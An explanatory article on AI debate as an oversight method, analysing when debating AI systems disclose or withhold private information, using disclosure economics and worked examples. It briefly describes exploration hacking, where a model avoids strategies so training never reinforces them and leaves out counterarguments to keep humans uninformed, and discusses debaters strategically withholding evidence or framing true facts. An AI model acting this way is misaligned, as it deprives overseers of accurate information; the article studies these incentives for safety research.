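# Incentives for contributing private information in AI debate

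## How AI debate works and what its debaters know

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI system. The judge's verdict sets the reward each debater learns to seek in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as one way to achieve scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work is too complex for their supervisors to check directly.

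Debaters are useful to a judge because they have private information, meaning knowledge relevant to the question that one debater has and the judge or the other debater lacks. But debaters are rewarded for winning, and mentioning a fact the judge needs can make a debater lose. The value of a debate therefore depends a good deal on when trying to win leads debaters to reveal private information and when it leads them to withhold it.

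### The game and its reward

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge in ordinary language, for instance to choose whichever side said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater gains exactly what the other loses. A win might score 1 and a loss −1, for example.

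Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. Each debater raises a useful fact because they were losing without it. Many other relevant facts, such as Bali having nicer beaches, never come up, because the debate follows a single line of argument and doesn't list every consideration. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

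Zero-sum rewards can depend on how much a debater wins by. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a formal game in which each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1. A debater's reward is the distance between its rival's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief. If the debaters answer 0.8 and 0.3 and the judge's final belief is 0.7, the first is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, so the first gains 0.3 and the second loses 0.3.

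Some experiments use rewards that are only roughly zero-sum. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally assigned to that debater's answer. At 50–50, both debaters score −1. At 90–10, they score about −0.15 and −3.32. The debaters still want opposite outcomes, but the sum of their scores varies, and compared with 50–50, a confident defeat lowers a debater's score much more than a confident win raises it.

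Debate protocols also differ in who picks the answers. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose, and both may choose the same answer; they consider it an advantage that neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one correct and one incorrect answer instead, so that the debaters disagree and the result can be scored against a known truth. This difference matters a lot for private information, because a debater assigned a false answer has a strong incentive to withhold evidence for the true one, whereas a debater free to choose could switch to the true answer and use the evidence. A third arrangement gives the two debaters different roles. In one protocol from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice answers, Bob criticises the answer, and Alice responds. The judge then decides only whether Alice's original answer was correct, and Bob wins if it was wrong.

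Debate is mainly a training method. Irving and colleagues note that once the debaters are trained, a developer can stop the debate after the opening answers. The incentives to disclose or withhold information therefore matter during training, when they shape which answers and arguments earn reward.

### Why an overseer would want this

Developers already train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training with raters who can't do this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist little reason to be right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a more current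 example, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences and even an expert would struggle to judge the result directly.

Debate is supposed to help a judge because following an argument can be easier than producing it. An amateur Go player cannot tell whether a professional's move was good, but can watch another professional play against it and count the score at the end. Similarly, a judge might miss the flaw in a research project but recognise it when a rival debater points it out.

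One simpler alternative to debate is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI system rates a model's outputs and the developer trains the model on those ratings. RLAIF is attractive because many of the qualities that developers care about have no automatic test, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle. In a post that shares its title with the paper on debate and RLAIF, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that should write maintainable code, not just code that passes tests. Plain RLAIF has no competing model with an incentive to point out what the AI judge missed. The two methods can overlap, since a debate may also have an AI judge.

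The other comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues, who introduced it as a baseline, assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and doubled its space for text and quotations, so that each round contained as much argument as a debate round. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge hears from one expert it cannot trust and nobody contradicts that expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Evidence against the consultant's answer reaches the judge only if the judge asks the right question or the consultant volunteers it, whereas in a debate a second informed debater gains by raising it.

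### Three kinds of private information

The simplest kind of private information is a document that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The debaters had the full text, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short extracts they quoted. A debater with enough space could close this gap by quoting the whole story.

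Quotation helps the judge much less when a debater's advantage is expertise acquired in training. In one of the physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues used, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The judge has every fact about the situation but lacks the concepts needed to make sense of them. Barnes and colleagues had also tried hidden texts, and settled on physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. Debaters can also differ from each other in expertise. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, gives the example of models that developers have specialised on medical, legal or scientific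 texts.

A conclusion may also be private because reaching it takes a long computation. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some enormous number. The judge can understand the question and test a single number for primality, but can't count all the primes. So Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes about twenty halvings. The judge never sees the full computation, and Bob conveys what he knows by pointing, step by step, to where Alice went wrong.

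Experiments differ in which kind of knowledge gap they test. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) relied on an expertise gap and gave its debaters no hidden text.

It also matters who lacks the information. In Kovařík and Carey's basic model, both debaters know everything about the situation and the judge does not, so each debater can supply whatever the other leaves out. They mention as an extension that each debater might know only part of the situation. Some facts would then be known to only one debater, and if that debater left them out, the other could not supply them.

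### Checkable evidence and cheap talk

A debater may know something but be unable to get the judge to believe it. Checkable evidence is a statement that the judge can verify, so a debater can withhold it but cannot fake it. In game theory, cheap talk means statements that the listener cannot verify and that do not directly affect the speaker's payoff.

The debates that Michael and colleagues ran contained both statements the judge could verify and statements the judge could not. A debater's turn could hold up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations from the story. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew they were verbatim, but had no such assurance about the surrounding prose. Irving and colleagues give the limiting case of a coin flip that the judge never sees. Two debaters who have seen the coin cannot usefully debate whether it landed heads,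 because each can assert either result equally well.

Kovařík and Carey let the judge verify only one elementary fact per debate, but that can be enough to deter lying. If a debater lies about such a fact, the opponent can point this out, the judge can check that claim, and the liar is penalized. Lying therefore loses, so Kovařík and Carey restrict their analysis to truthful claims. This argument assumes the opponent knows that the claim is false. If only one debater knows the fact, the judge may use the one check on another claim and miss the lie, so a claim that is checkable in principle may work as cheap talk in practice.

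Verifying quotations stops debaters from forging them, but debaters can still choose what to quote, and a genuine quotation can mislead without the sentence that follows it. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue that even debaters who make only correct claims and lead the judge to the correct verdict can still choose which claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. These choices let them shape what the judge learns about other matters.

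### Equilibrium and the decision to take part

Theorists usually ask what debaters would do in equilibrium, where no debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this as each debater playing its best response to the other's strategy. Developers care about equilibria because training rewards debaters for winning and, if all goes well, this moves them towards an equilibrium.

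The definition doesn't require debaters to disclose what they know. If a debater wins 60 per cent of the time by withholding a fact its rival doesn't know, and 40 per cent by revealing it, withholding is the better reply. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of their game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They base this hope on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but that claim concerns false statements and has little bearing on withheld facts. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give a debater the same expected reward, but they may give the judge different information.

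An equilibrium within a debate also doesn't determine whether a debater would enter it. The participation condition requires that a debater's expected payoff from entering be at least as high as from staying out. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, staying out is worth 0, and arguing lowers a debater's payoff by *c*. A debater with probability *p* of winning should then enter only when 2*p* − 1 is at least *c*. An evenly matched debater has *p* = ½ and would decline whenever *c* is positive. In ordinary training, the developer decides whether the model debates and the model can't opt out, so the condition applies mainly where a debater, or whoever runs it, can refuse.

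### The pooled-knowledge benchmark

The natural way to measure how much a real debate loses is to compare it with the pooled-knowledge benchmark, which is the result if everything the debaters know reached a perfect judge without taking any time or effort. Young works out a version of this benchmark, the score of the best output that two models' combined knowledge could support, and describes the resulting advantage of debate as an upper bound. The benchmark makes four assumptions, each of which can fail in a real debate.

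1. The debaters disclose all the relevant knowledge they have. Real debaters can withhold what hurts them. Even the holiday debate discloses only one line of argument, although a good judge might still reach the verdict that full disclosure would have produced.

2. The judge is perfect and draws the right conclusion from whatever comes out. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, and about arguments built on concepts that the judge cannot follow. Young adds that a noisy judge may fail to recognise a better answer when only one debater knew it.

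3. Both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, far more than any real debater could run, and they design protocols that need many fewer. Training can also stop short of good play. UK AISI describes exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them; one of its examples is a model that leaves out good counterarguments because it doesn't want humans to know about them.

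4. Arguing is free. In practice debaters use computation and judges use time, which Irving and colleagues already listed as expensive in 2018. Young's model includes a fixed cost for each additional debater, so that at some point another source of knowledge adds less than it costs. The judge's patience is a cost of its own. Kovařík and Carey let their judge process only a limited number of pieces of evidence, and under such a limit even two debaters with nothing to hide must leave something out.

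## Why rivals disclose evidence that can be checked

A debater rewarded for winning will disclose a checkable fact if the judge is more likely to side with the debater after seeing the fact than after hearing nothing. The effect of the fact is fairly easy to predict because the judge can verify it. Most of the theory of disclosure is about the effect of silence, which is harder to predict. Economists developed this theory for sellers and buyers, and for litigants and courts, decades before anyone proposed AI debate. A debater with private information is in roughly the same position as a seller who knows how good a product is, and the judge is in the buyer's position.

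### How silence can give a party away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", they can conclude that he has exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". The seller knows that buyers will pay only for the lowest number consistent with his statement, so he tells them the true number.

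Economists call this unravelling. A seller with a full box gains by saying so. Buyers then expect fewer apples from a seller who stays silent, so a seller with 99 apples also has a reason to speak up, and so on down to the empty box.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman can always report everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product's quality than the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average. If concealing data raised the estimate for some products and lowered it for none, the estimates would be too high on average. So concealing data never raises the estimate, and the salesman might as well disclose everything that matters to the buyer.

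Both arguments hold even without a rival. Grossman considers a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading them. If unravelling worked perfectly in AI oversight, a single AI adviser facing a sufficiently suspicious judge would disclose everything relevant, and the judge would not need a debate.

Unravelling depends, though, on how the judge responds to reports and what the judge knows. Milgrom mentions another equilibrium of his game, in which the buyer ignores the salesman's reports and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. He rules it out by requiring the buyer to act on any informative report. This is reasonable when reports can be checked, but uninformative equilibria are much harder to rule out when they can't. The judge must also know which side the missing evidence would favour and be sure that the silent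 party has it.

### When the judge cannot tell ignorance from concealment

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom says his own model has a similar assumption, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests relaxing this assumption by making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but does not pursue the idea.

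Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Economists took from this paper a model in which the informed party may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, build on that model and explain why it stops the unravelling. By staying silent, a party with bad evidence can pass for one with no evidence, so the judge has to allow for both possibilities.

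A numerical case shows how much this hides. Suppose a debater argues for "yes" on a question where the judge starts at 50 per cent. With probability *p* the debater has a piece of evidence that would, if disclosed, move the judge to some probability of "yes", and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The debater wants that probability to be as high as possible, so it discloses evidence above some threshold *t* and hides the rest. If the debater is silent, either it had nothing, which leaves the judge at ½, or it is hiding something between 0 and *t*, which on average is worth *t*/2. At the threshold, disclosing and hiding must be equally good for the debater, so Kartik and colleagues' condition becomes

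*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*]

The threshold is about 0.41 if the debater has evidence half the time, 0.24 if it has evidence 90 per cent of the time and 0.09 at 99 per cent. As *p* approaches 1, the unravelling becomes complete again. Even at *p* = 0.5, the debater discloses some mildly unfavourable evidence. Evidence that puts "yes" at 45 per cent is worse for it than the judge's starting point, but better than what the judge would infer from silence.

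The judge therefore learns more from a party that it believes to be well informed. When the debaters in an AI debate have read a story hidden from the judge, the judge knows that they have the whole text, so if a debater fails to quote a passage that would settle the question in its favour, the judge can reasonably conclude that no such passage exists. When the debaters' advantage is expertise from training, the judge usually cannot tell whether a model knows a particular fact, so Dye's problem applies in full.

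### What a rival adds

To interpret a debater's silence correctly, a judge needs to know what evidence might exist, which side it would favour and how likely the silent debater is to have it. A judge who knows much less than the debaters is unlikely to interpret silence well.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between parties with verifiable information can make up for a judge's weaknesses. They found that a judge who is strategically sophisticated, and well informed about the issue and what the parties want, may not need competition. Competition is not enough in general for an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and sophistication. Debaters with a zero-sum reward have completely opposed interests.

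The incentive to disclose is easiest to see when both debaters hold the same checkable proof. If the judge is about to pick the wrong answer, the debater who is about to lose will show the proof to reverse the result. Alice brought up the passport in the holiday debate for the same reason. The judge has to recognise a proof when one appears, but doesn't have to consider what the debaters left out.

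Kartik and colleagues note that most work on disclosure by several parties, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assumes that the informed parties all have the same information. Two AI systems may well have different information. The argument fails if only one of them has the proof and disclosing it would make that system lose.

### An example with two debaters

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, each equally likely to be true. Alice argues for A and Bob for B, and the reward is zero-sum. Each debater independently has a probability *q* = 0.5 of holding a proof of the true answer, and the judge can check any proof that is presented. A debater without a proof cannot show that they lack one.

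If A is true, there are four equally likely cases: both debaters have the proof, only Alice does, only Bob does, or neither does. Alice discloses the proof whenever she has it because it wins her the debate, while Bob always withholds it because it would make him lose. So the judge sees the proof in the two cases where Alice has it, or 50 per cent of the time. Under the pooled-knowledge benchmark, the judge would also see it when only Bob has it, or 75 per cent of the time in total. The same holds with the names swapped if B is true.

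When neither debater shows a proof, the judge considers A and B equally likely, because Alice would be silent as often if A were true as Bob would be if B were true. The judge then guesses and is right half the time. Overall accuracy is therefore 50 + 25 = 75 per cent in the debate and 75 + 12.5 = 87.5 per cent with pooling.

Without Bob, Alice is a single advocate for A, as in consultancy. She shows a proof only if A is true and she has one, which happens 25 per cent of the time. She is silent the other 75 per cent of the time, either because B is true (50 per cent) or because A is true but she has no proof (25 per cent). A judge who works this out will pick B whenever Alice is silent, and will be right 25 + 50 = 75 per cent of the time. A naive judge, who takes evidence at face value and ignores silence, will guess when Alice is silent and be right 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 per cent of the time.

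| Arrangement | Judge sees a proof | Judge is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled knowledge | 75% | 87.5% |
| Debate | 50% | 75% |
| Single advocate, judge reads silence correctly | 25% | 75% |
| Single advocate, judge ignores silence | 25% | 62.5% |

Adding Bob improves a naive judge's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points but doesn't improve the accuracy of a sophisticated judge, who reads silence correctly. Bob's new evidence doesn't help there because the sophisticated judge already picks B after Alice's silence. If Bob then proves B, the judge becomes certain but makes the same choice. If Bob is silent too, the judge is left at 50–50 and can only guess. Bob's evidence would still be valuable if the judge could make use of being certain, for example by sending only the doubtful cases to a human expert.

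Bob's presence does not make Alice disclose more. She shows every proof of A and no proof of B whether or not he is there. Kartik and colleagues prove a more general version of this for senders whose evidence is independent given the truth and whose payoffs are linear in the judge's belief. If sending a message does not reduce a sender's payoff, each sender discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone. The judge still gains from a second sender, because that sender makes its own selective disclosures.

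Opposition between the two parties helps only because the judge is naive. Suppose that Bob joins Alice in arguing for A. The judge then sees a proof 37.5 per cent of the time, and a naive judge is right 68.75 per cent of the time, which is worse than in the debate. A judge who interprets silence correctly would pick B whenever both advocates were silent, and would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, as often as with pooled knowledge. For that judge, two advocates on the same side are better than two opponents in this example. The case for making them rivals is that real judges, especially weak AI judges, may be far from perfect at interpreting silence.

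The debate is less accurate than pooling in only one kind of case, when the only debater with the proof is the one it hurts. This happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and the judge guesses wrong in half of these debates, so the shortfall in accuracy is *q*(1 − *q*)/2, which is 12.5 percentage points at *q* = 0.5 and 4.5 points at *q* = 0.1 or *q* = 0.9. If the debaters always held the same evidence, as Milgrom and Roberts assume, this case could never arise, but there would also be less to gain from pooling.

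Rivalry also protects a naive judge less well when one debater knows more than the other. Suppose Alice has a 90 per cent chance of holding the proof and Bob only 10 per cent. The judge still sees a proof in half of all debates. But when both are silent, B is true nine times out of ten, because Alice would probably have proved A if it were true. A naive judge who guesses at random when both are silent is right 75 per cent of the time overall. A judge who rules against Alice in those cases is right 95 per cent of the time, close to the 95.5 per cent that pooling would give.

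In legal terms, the judge does better by putting the burden of proof on Alice. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which two opposed parties make their cases to an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. The adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, which Shin attributes to the arbitrator's ability to allocate the burden of proof under that procedure. For a debate between unequal models, this suggests telling the judge which model is likely to know more, so that the judge can hold that model's silence against it.

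### When disclosure is costly or checking is imperfect

We have so far assumed that disclosure uses none of the debater's resources, but it may use some, such as computation or space in a limited transcript. Kartik and colleagues show that a rival can then lead a debater to disclose less.

Suppose a debater's evidence would put the judge's belief at 50 per cent, while silence would leave it at 30 per cent. Suppose also that disclosing is as bad for the debater as losing 20 points of the judge's belief. With no rival, the debater is just willing to disclose. Now add a rival who may also disclose something. The debater believes its own evidence, so if it stays silent, it expects the rival's disclosure to move the judge, on average, from 30 towards 50. If it expects the judge to end up at 40 on average after its silence, disclosing gains only 10 points, too little to make up for the 20-point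 drawback.

The rival still contributes its own evidence, so the judge could end up better or worse off overall. Kartik and colleagues find that the judge can be worse off with two senders than with one, even when the senders want opposite things. They treat this as a warning about arguments for adversarial procedures in arbitration and litigation, where disclosure is expensive. If a sender loses something by concealing evidence rather than by disclosing it, the effect reverses, so each sender's disclosure encourages the other's and the judge always gains from a second sender.

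The judge may also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the *k* most favourable pieces. The buyer then assumes that everything left out is no more favourable than the least favourable piece reported. Debaters with a quotation limit are in a similar position, so the judge should make the same assumption about what they leave out.

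Many claims in a real debate can be only partly checked. A judge may catch a gross distortion but miss a slight one. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models news sources that observe the same facts and can misreport them, but lose more the larger the distortion. A second source with the opposite bias restrains the first but adds distortions of its own. The model has many equilibria with either one source or two, and a sufficiently sceptical audience can get almost full information from a single source and be better off than with two.

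Sanesi and Vaccari compare the two arrangements using the same rule for selecting an equilibrium. Under that rule, the audience gains from the second source if misreporting is costly enough for that source, and always gains if the two sources are symmetric. As the second source's cost of misreporting rises, the errors it introduces disappear, but it still restrains the first source. In a debate, this would mean that a critic is worth adding only if its claims are at least reasonably checkable.

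### When rivals reveal everything

Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, model senders who each choose an experiment, meaning a test whose result depends on the truth. The judge sees which experiments the senders chose and how they came out. The senders' payoffs depend only on the judge's final belief and always add up to zero. With two possible answers, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium, unless the senders don't care what the judge learns. This result seems to conflict with the two-debater example.

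The argument starts much like Milgrom's. Either sender could choose a test that settles the question, so each can guarantee itself the payoff from full disclosure. Because the game is zero-sum, neither can get more than that in equilibrium. Ravindran and Cui then show that whenever some doubt remains, at least one sender can exploit it to get more than its full-disclosure payoff.

In the running example, a judge starts at 50 per cent and sides with Alice only if at least 60 per cent sure of A. If the truth always came out, Alice would win half the time. Suppose Bob chooses a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. Alice can respond with a test that always reports A when A is true, and also reports A one time in six when B is true. If her test reports A and Bob's reports B, her result multiplies the odds of A by 6 and his multiplies them by ¼. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, or exactly 60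 per cent, so the judge still sides with Alice. She now wins whenever A is true and a sixth of the time when B is true, about 58 per cent overall. Bob would have done better to reveal the truth, so his 80 per cent test can't be part of an equilibrium.

With more than two possible answers, debaters reveal all their information in every equilibrium only if, for each pair of answers, at least one debater's payoff is not a linear function of how the judge divides its belief between them. If the judge chooses from a finite set of actions, this generally means that each possible answer must have a different best action. When two answers call for the same action, the judge may never learn which is true, but still learns enough to act correctly. Debaters can then still choose, to some extent, which true facts to present, as Holland and colleagues describe.

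A debater whose reward is linear in the judge's belief has no reason to prefer an informative test. The judge's expected belief after any test equals its belief before the test, so the debater expects the same reward whichever test it chooses. Kovařík and Carey's reward is linear in this way if the debaters' answers are fixed at 0 and 1. A reward for winning or losing is not linear, because it jumps at the point where the judge changes sides.

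The two-debater example has this kind of win-or-lose reward, but the judge sees a proof only half the time. This is because Alice and Bob already know what evidence they have when they decide whether to disclose it, whereas Ravindran and Cui's senders commit to an experiment before they know how it will turn out and then can't hide the result.

The outcome in the example changes greatly if, before looking for a proof, each debater publicly commits either to publish whatever it finds or to publish only what helps its side. Suppose the judge draws the correct inference when neither shows a proof. If both commit to publishing everything, each wins half the time. If only Alice is selective, the judge rules for Bob when no proof is shown, since she might be hiding one, and her chance of winning falls to 37.5 per cent. If only Bob is selective, the judge rules for Alice when no proof is shown,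 and she wins 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if she were selective too. Each debater therefore does better by committing to publish everything, whatever the other does, so both commit to it and the judge reaches the 87.5 per cent accuracy of pooled knowledge. The commitments must be binding, because Alice would otherwise back out after finding a proof of B.

Even with commitment, the judge does not reach 100 per cent, because neither debater has a test that always settles the question. Ravindran and Cui's theorem assumes that the senders have a wide choice of experiments. When their choice is very limited, the result fails and zero-sum competition can reduce what the judge learns.

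An ordinary AI debate is closer to the original example than to the version with commitment, because the debaters bring what they learned in training and decide as they go what to mention. Commitment is more realistic for evidence they have yet to gather. A developer could, for instance, make a debater specify a search or a code test in advance and send the output straight to the judge. Ravindran and Cui find that full revelation usually still occurs if senders start with some private information, as long as that information leaves them in some doubt about the truth. Their extension does not cover a debater that already holds a proof against its own side. Such a debater would have a reason to disclose the proof only if it were rewarded for something other than winning.

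## How much a second debater's knowledge can add

Even if both debaters disclosed everything they knew, the second could add only what the first had not already said. Young represents each debater's knowledge geometrically and derives a formula for the most that a debate between two AI systems can gain over the better system working alone.

### Knowledge as a set of directions

Young represents every possible answer as an arrow in a high-dimensional space, whose direction represents the answer's content. Each debater can produce only the arrows in its own subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. If one dimension stood for medical content and another for legal content, a debater trained only on medical texts could use the medical dimension but not the legal one.

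The ideal answer is a vector pointing in a fixed direction, *w*, and any other answer's score is its component along *w*. The formulas assume that every vector has length 1, so an answer pointing exactly along *w* scores 1 and an answer at right angles to it scores 0. Alice's best answer is the vector in her subspace closest to *w*. Its score, *K_A*, equals the length of the projection of *w* onto her subspace. Bob's best score is *K_B*. Alice is whichever debater does better alone, so *K_A* is at least as large as *K_B*.

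Young uses principal angles to compare what the two debaters know. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in Alice's subspace and any direction in Bob's. Each later one is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen from the same subspace, until no directions are left in one of the subspaces. The subspaces are identical if all the angles are zero, and the debaters' knowledge doesn't overlap if they are all 90 degrees.

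When an angle is greater than zero, Bob's direction is partly new to Alice. Young subtracts the part along Alice's matching direction and scales the rest to length 1, which gives one of Bob's private directions. The private information value, *η*, is the length of the projection of *w* onto the space spanned by all of Bob's private directions. Knowledge that only Bob has adds nothing to *η* if it is irrelevant to the question.

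Bob's private directions are at right angles to Alice's whole subspace, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the score of the best answer that their combined knowledge could support:

*K_AB*² = *K_A*² + *η*²

This is the pooled-knowledge benchmark in geometric form. The gain from debate, Δ, is the amount by which it exceeds Alice's solo score:

Δ = √(*K_A*² + *η*²) − *K_A*

Equivalently, Δ = *η*² / (*K_AB* + *K_A*). Because *K_AB* is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are *K_A* and *η*, it is at most *K_A* + *η*. The gain Δ therefore lies between *η*² / (2*K_A* + *η*) and *η*.

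### How large the gain can be

Suppose Alice scores 0.8 alone and Bob's private information is worth 0.1. The pooled score is √0.65, or about 0.806, so the debate adds about 0.006, which would rarely justify running a second AI system and a judge.

Suppose Alice knows only medicine and Bob only law, their subspaces are at right angles, and each scores 0.6 alone. Everything Bob knows is private, so *η* is 0.6 and the pooled score is √0.72, or about 0.85. Debate therefore gains about 0.25 over either debater alone. The remaining 0.15 depends on something neither debater knows.

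The gain changes smoothly between these two kinds of case, although Young describes a phase transition at *η* = *K_A*. When *η* is much smaller than *K_A*, the gain is negligible and grows with the square of *η*. When *η* is much larger, the gain grows in proportion to *η*, and Young calls debate essential. A small increase in *η* adds almost nothing to the gain when *η* is near zero, about 0.71 times the increase when *η* = *K_A*, and nearly the full increase when *η* is much larger than *K_A*.

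It is also unclear how often a debate could reach the proportional regime. With subspaces at right angles, *η* equals *K_B*, which by definition is no larger than *K_A*. In Young's other special case, every pair of matching directions is separated by the same angle *θ*, and *w* is equally aligned with all of them. Then *η* = *K_A* × tan(*θ*/2), and the gain is as follows.

| Angle between the debaters' directions | *η* as a share of *K_A* | Gain as a share of *K_A* |
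| --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 9% | 0.4% |
| 30° | 27% | 3.5% |
| 60° | 58% | 15% |
| 90° | 100% | 41% |

In both special cases, a second debater improves on the first by at most 41 per cent, because principal angles never exceed 90 degrees and tan(*θ*/2) is only 1 at that angle. Young writes that the gain grows without bound as the angle approaches 90 degrees, but that would be true of tan *θ*, not tan(*θ*/2). The gain is also limited because no answer scores above 1, so a debater that scores 0.8 alone can gain at most 0.2 from any partner.

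*η* can exceed *K_A* in other arrangements. Suppose each debater knows one direction and the two directions are 20 degrees apart. If *w* lies halfway between them, each debater scores 0.985 alone and pooling adds 0.015. If *w* lies in the same plane but perpendicular to that halfway line, each scores 0.17 alone, the pooled score is 1, and pooling adds 0.83. Similarly, if two people measure the same metal rod, one in winter and one in summer, their measurements are nearly identical, but neither person alone can tell how much the rod expanded.

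So a small angle between two debaters doesn't guarantee a small gain, because the gain also depends on the question. Young's statement that the gain vanishes as AI systems converge holds only if *w* favours what they share over how they differ. The second arrangement is fragile, though. Young's method scales every private direction to full length, however small the angle behind it, as if the debaters could use a tiny difference perfectly. If the rod were actually measured, a small error in either measurement could be larger than the expansion.

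### What each debater has to know

Young distinguishes shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge. Knowledge is shared when *η* is zero, meaning Alice alone can give the best pooled answer. It is one-sided when only one debater has relevant private knowledge, and compositional when the best answer requires private knowledge from both. Young claims that debate has a positive gain in both the one-sided and compositional cases.

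The one-sided claim conflicts with the formula. If only one debater has relevant private knowledge, that debater can produce the best pooled answer alone, so its solo score equals *K_AB* and Δ is zero. For instance, suppose both debaters have general knowledge, only Alice knows medicine, and the question requires nothing else. A perfect judge could score both answers and pick Alice's. A debate might still help an imperfect judge who didn't know which debater to believe, but Young's formula doesn't include that benefit.

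Young's example of one-sided knowledge is actually compositional. Both debaters have general knowledge, but Alice also knows medicine and Bob also knows law (the labels are added here for illustration). The ideal answer is half medicine and half law. Each debater scores 0.71 alone and the pooled score is 1, a gain of 0.29. Young says that Alice reveals the best answer in equilibrium, but she can't produce it because half of it is law.

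Young expects disclosure on the grounds that a debater who withholds private knowledge loses to an opponent who uses theirs. But the example doesn't specify either debater's reward, so we can't check that disclosure is an equilibrium. With the win-or-lose reward in the earlier two-debater example, each debater withheld any proof that favoured the other side.

For compositional knowledge, Young drops the linear score and grades an answer by the weaker of two components, one that only Alice can supply and one that only Bob can supply. A drug trial plan that had to be both medically sound and legal would be an example. Either debater alone scores zero. Alice proposes her half in the first round, Bob adds his in the second, and the combined answer scores above zero. This proves that a suitable protocol exists, but in it Bob completes Alice's answer, whereas a debater would normally attack it.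 Young also shows that a strong enough reward for winning stops debaters from combining what they know.

The formula therefore measures the value of combining the debaters' knowledge, assuming that debate does combine it. Young writes that debate in equilibrium can reach any output in "either model's subspace", but the formula uses the sum of the two subspaces, which also contains answers that neither debater could give alone. If debate could reach only answers that one debater could give alone, the best would score *K_A* and the gain would always be zero.

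Young treats Δ as an upper bound, but a real system could do better than the formula allows. The basic model assumes that the debaters' knowledge is fixed, whereas a real system that reads its opponent's argument may recall something it would not otherwise have used.

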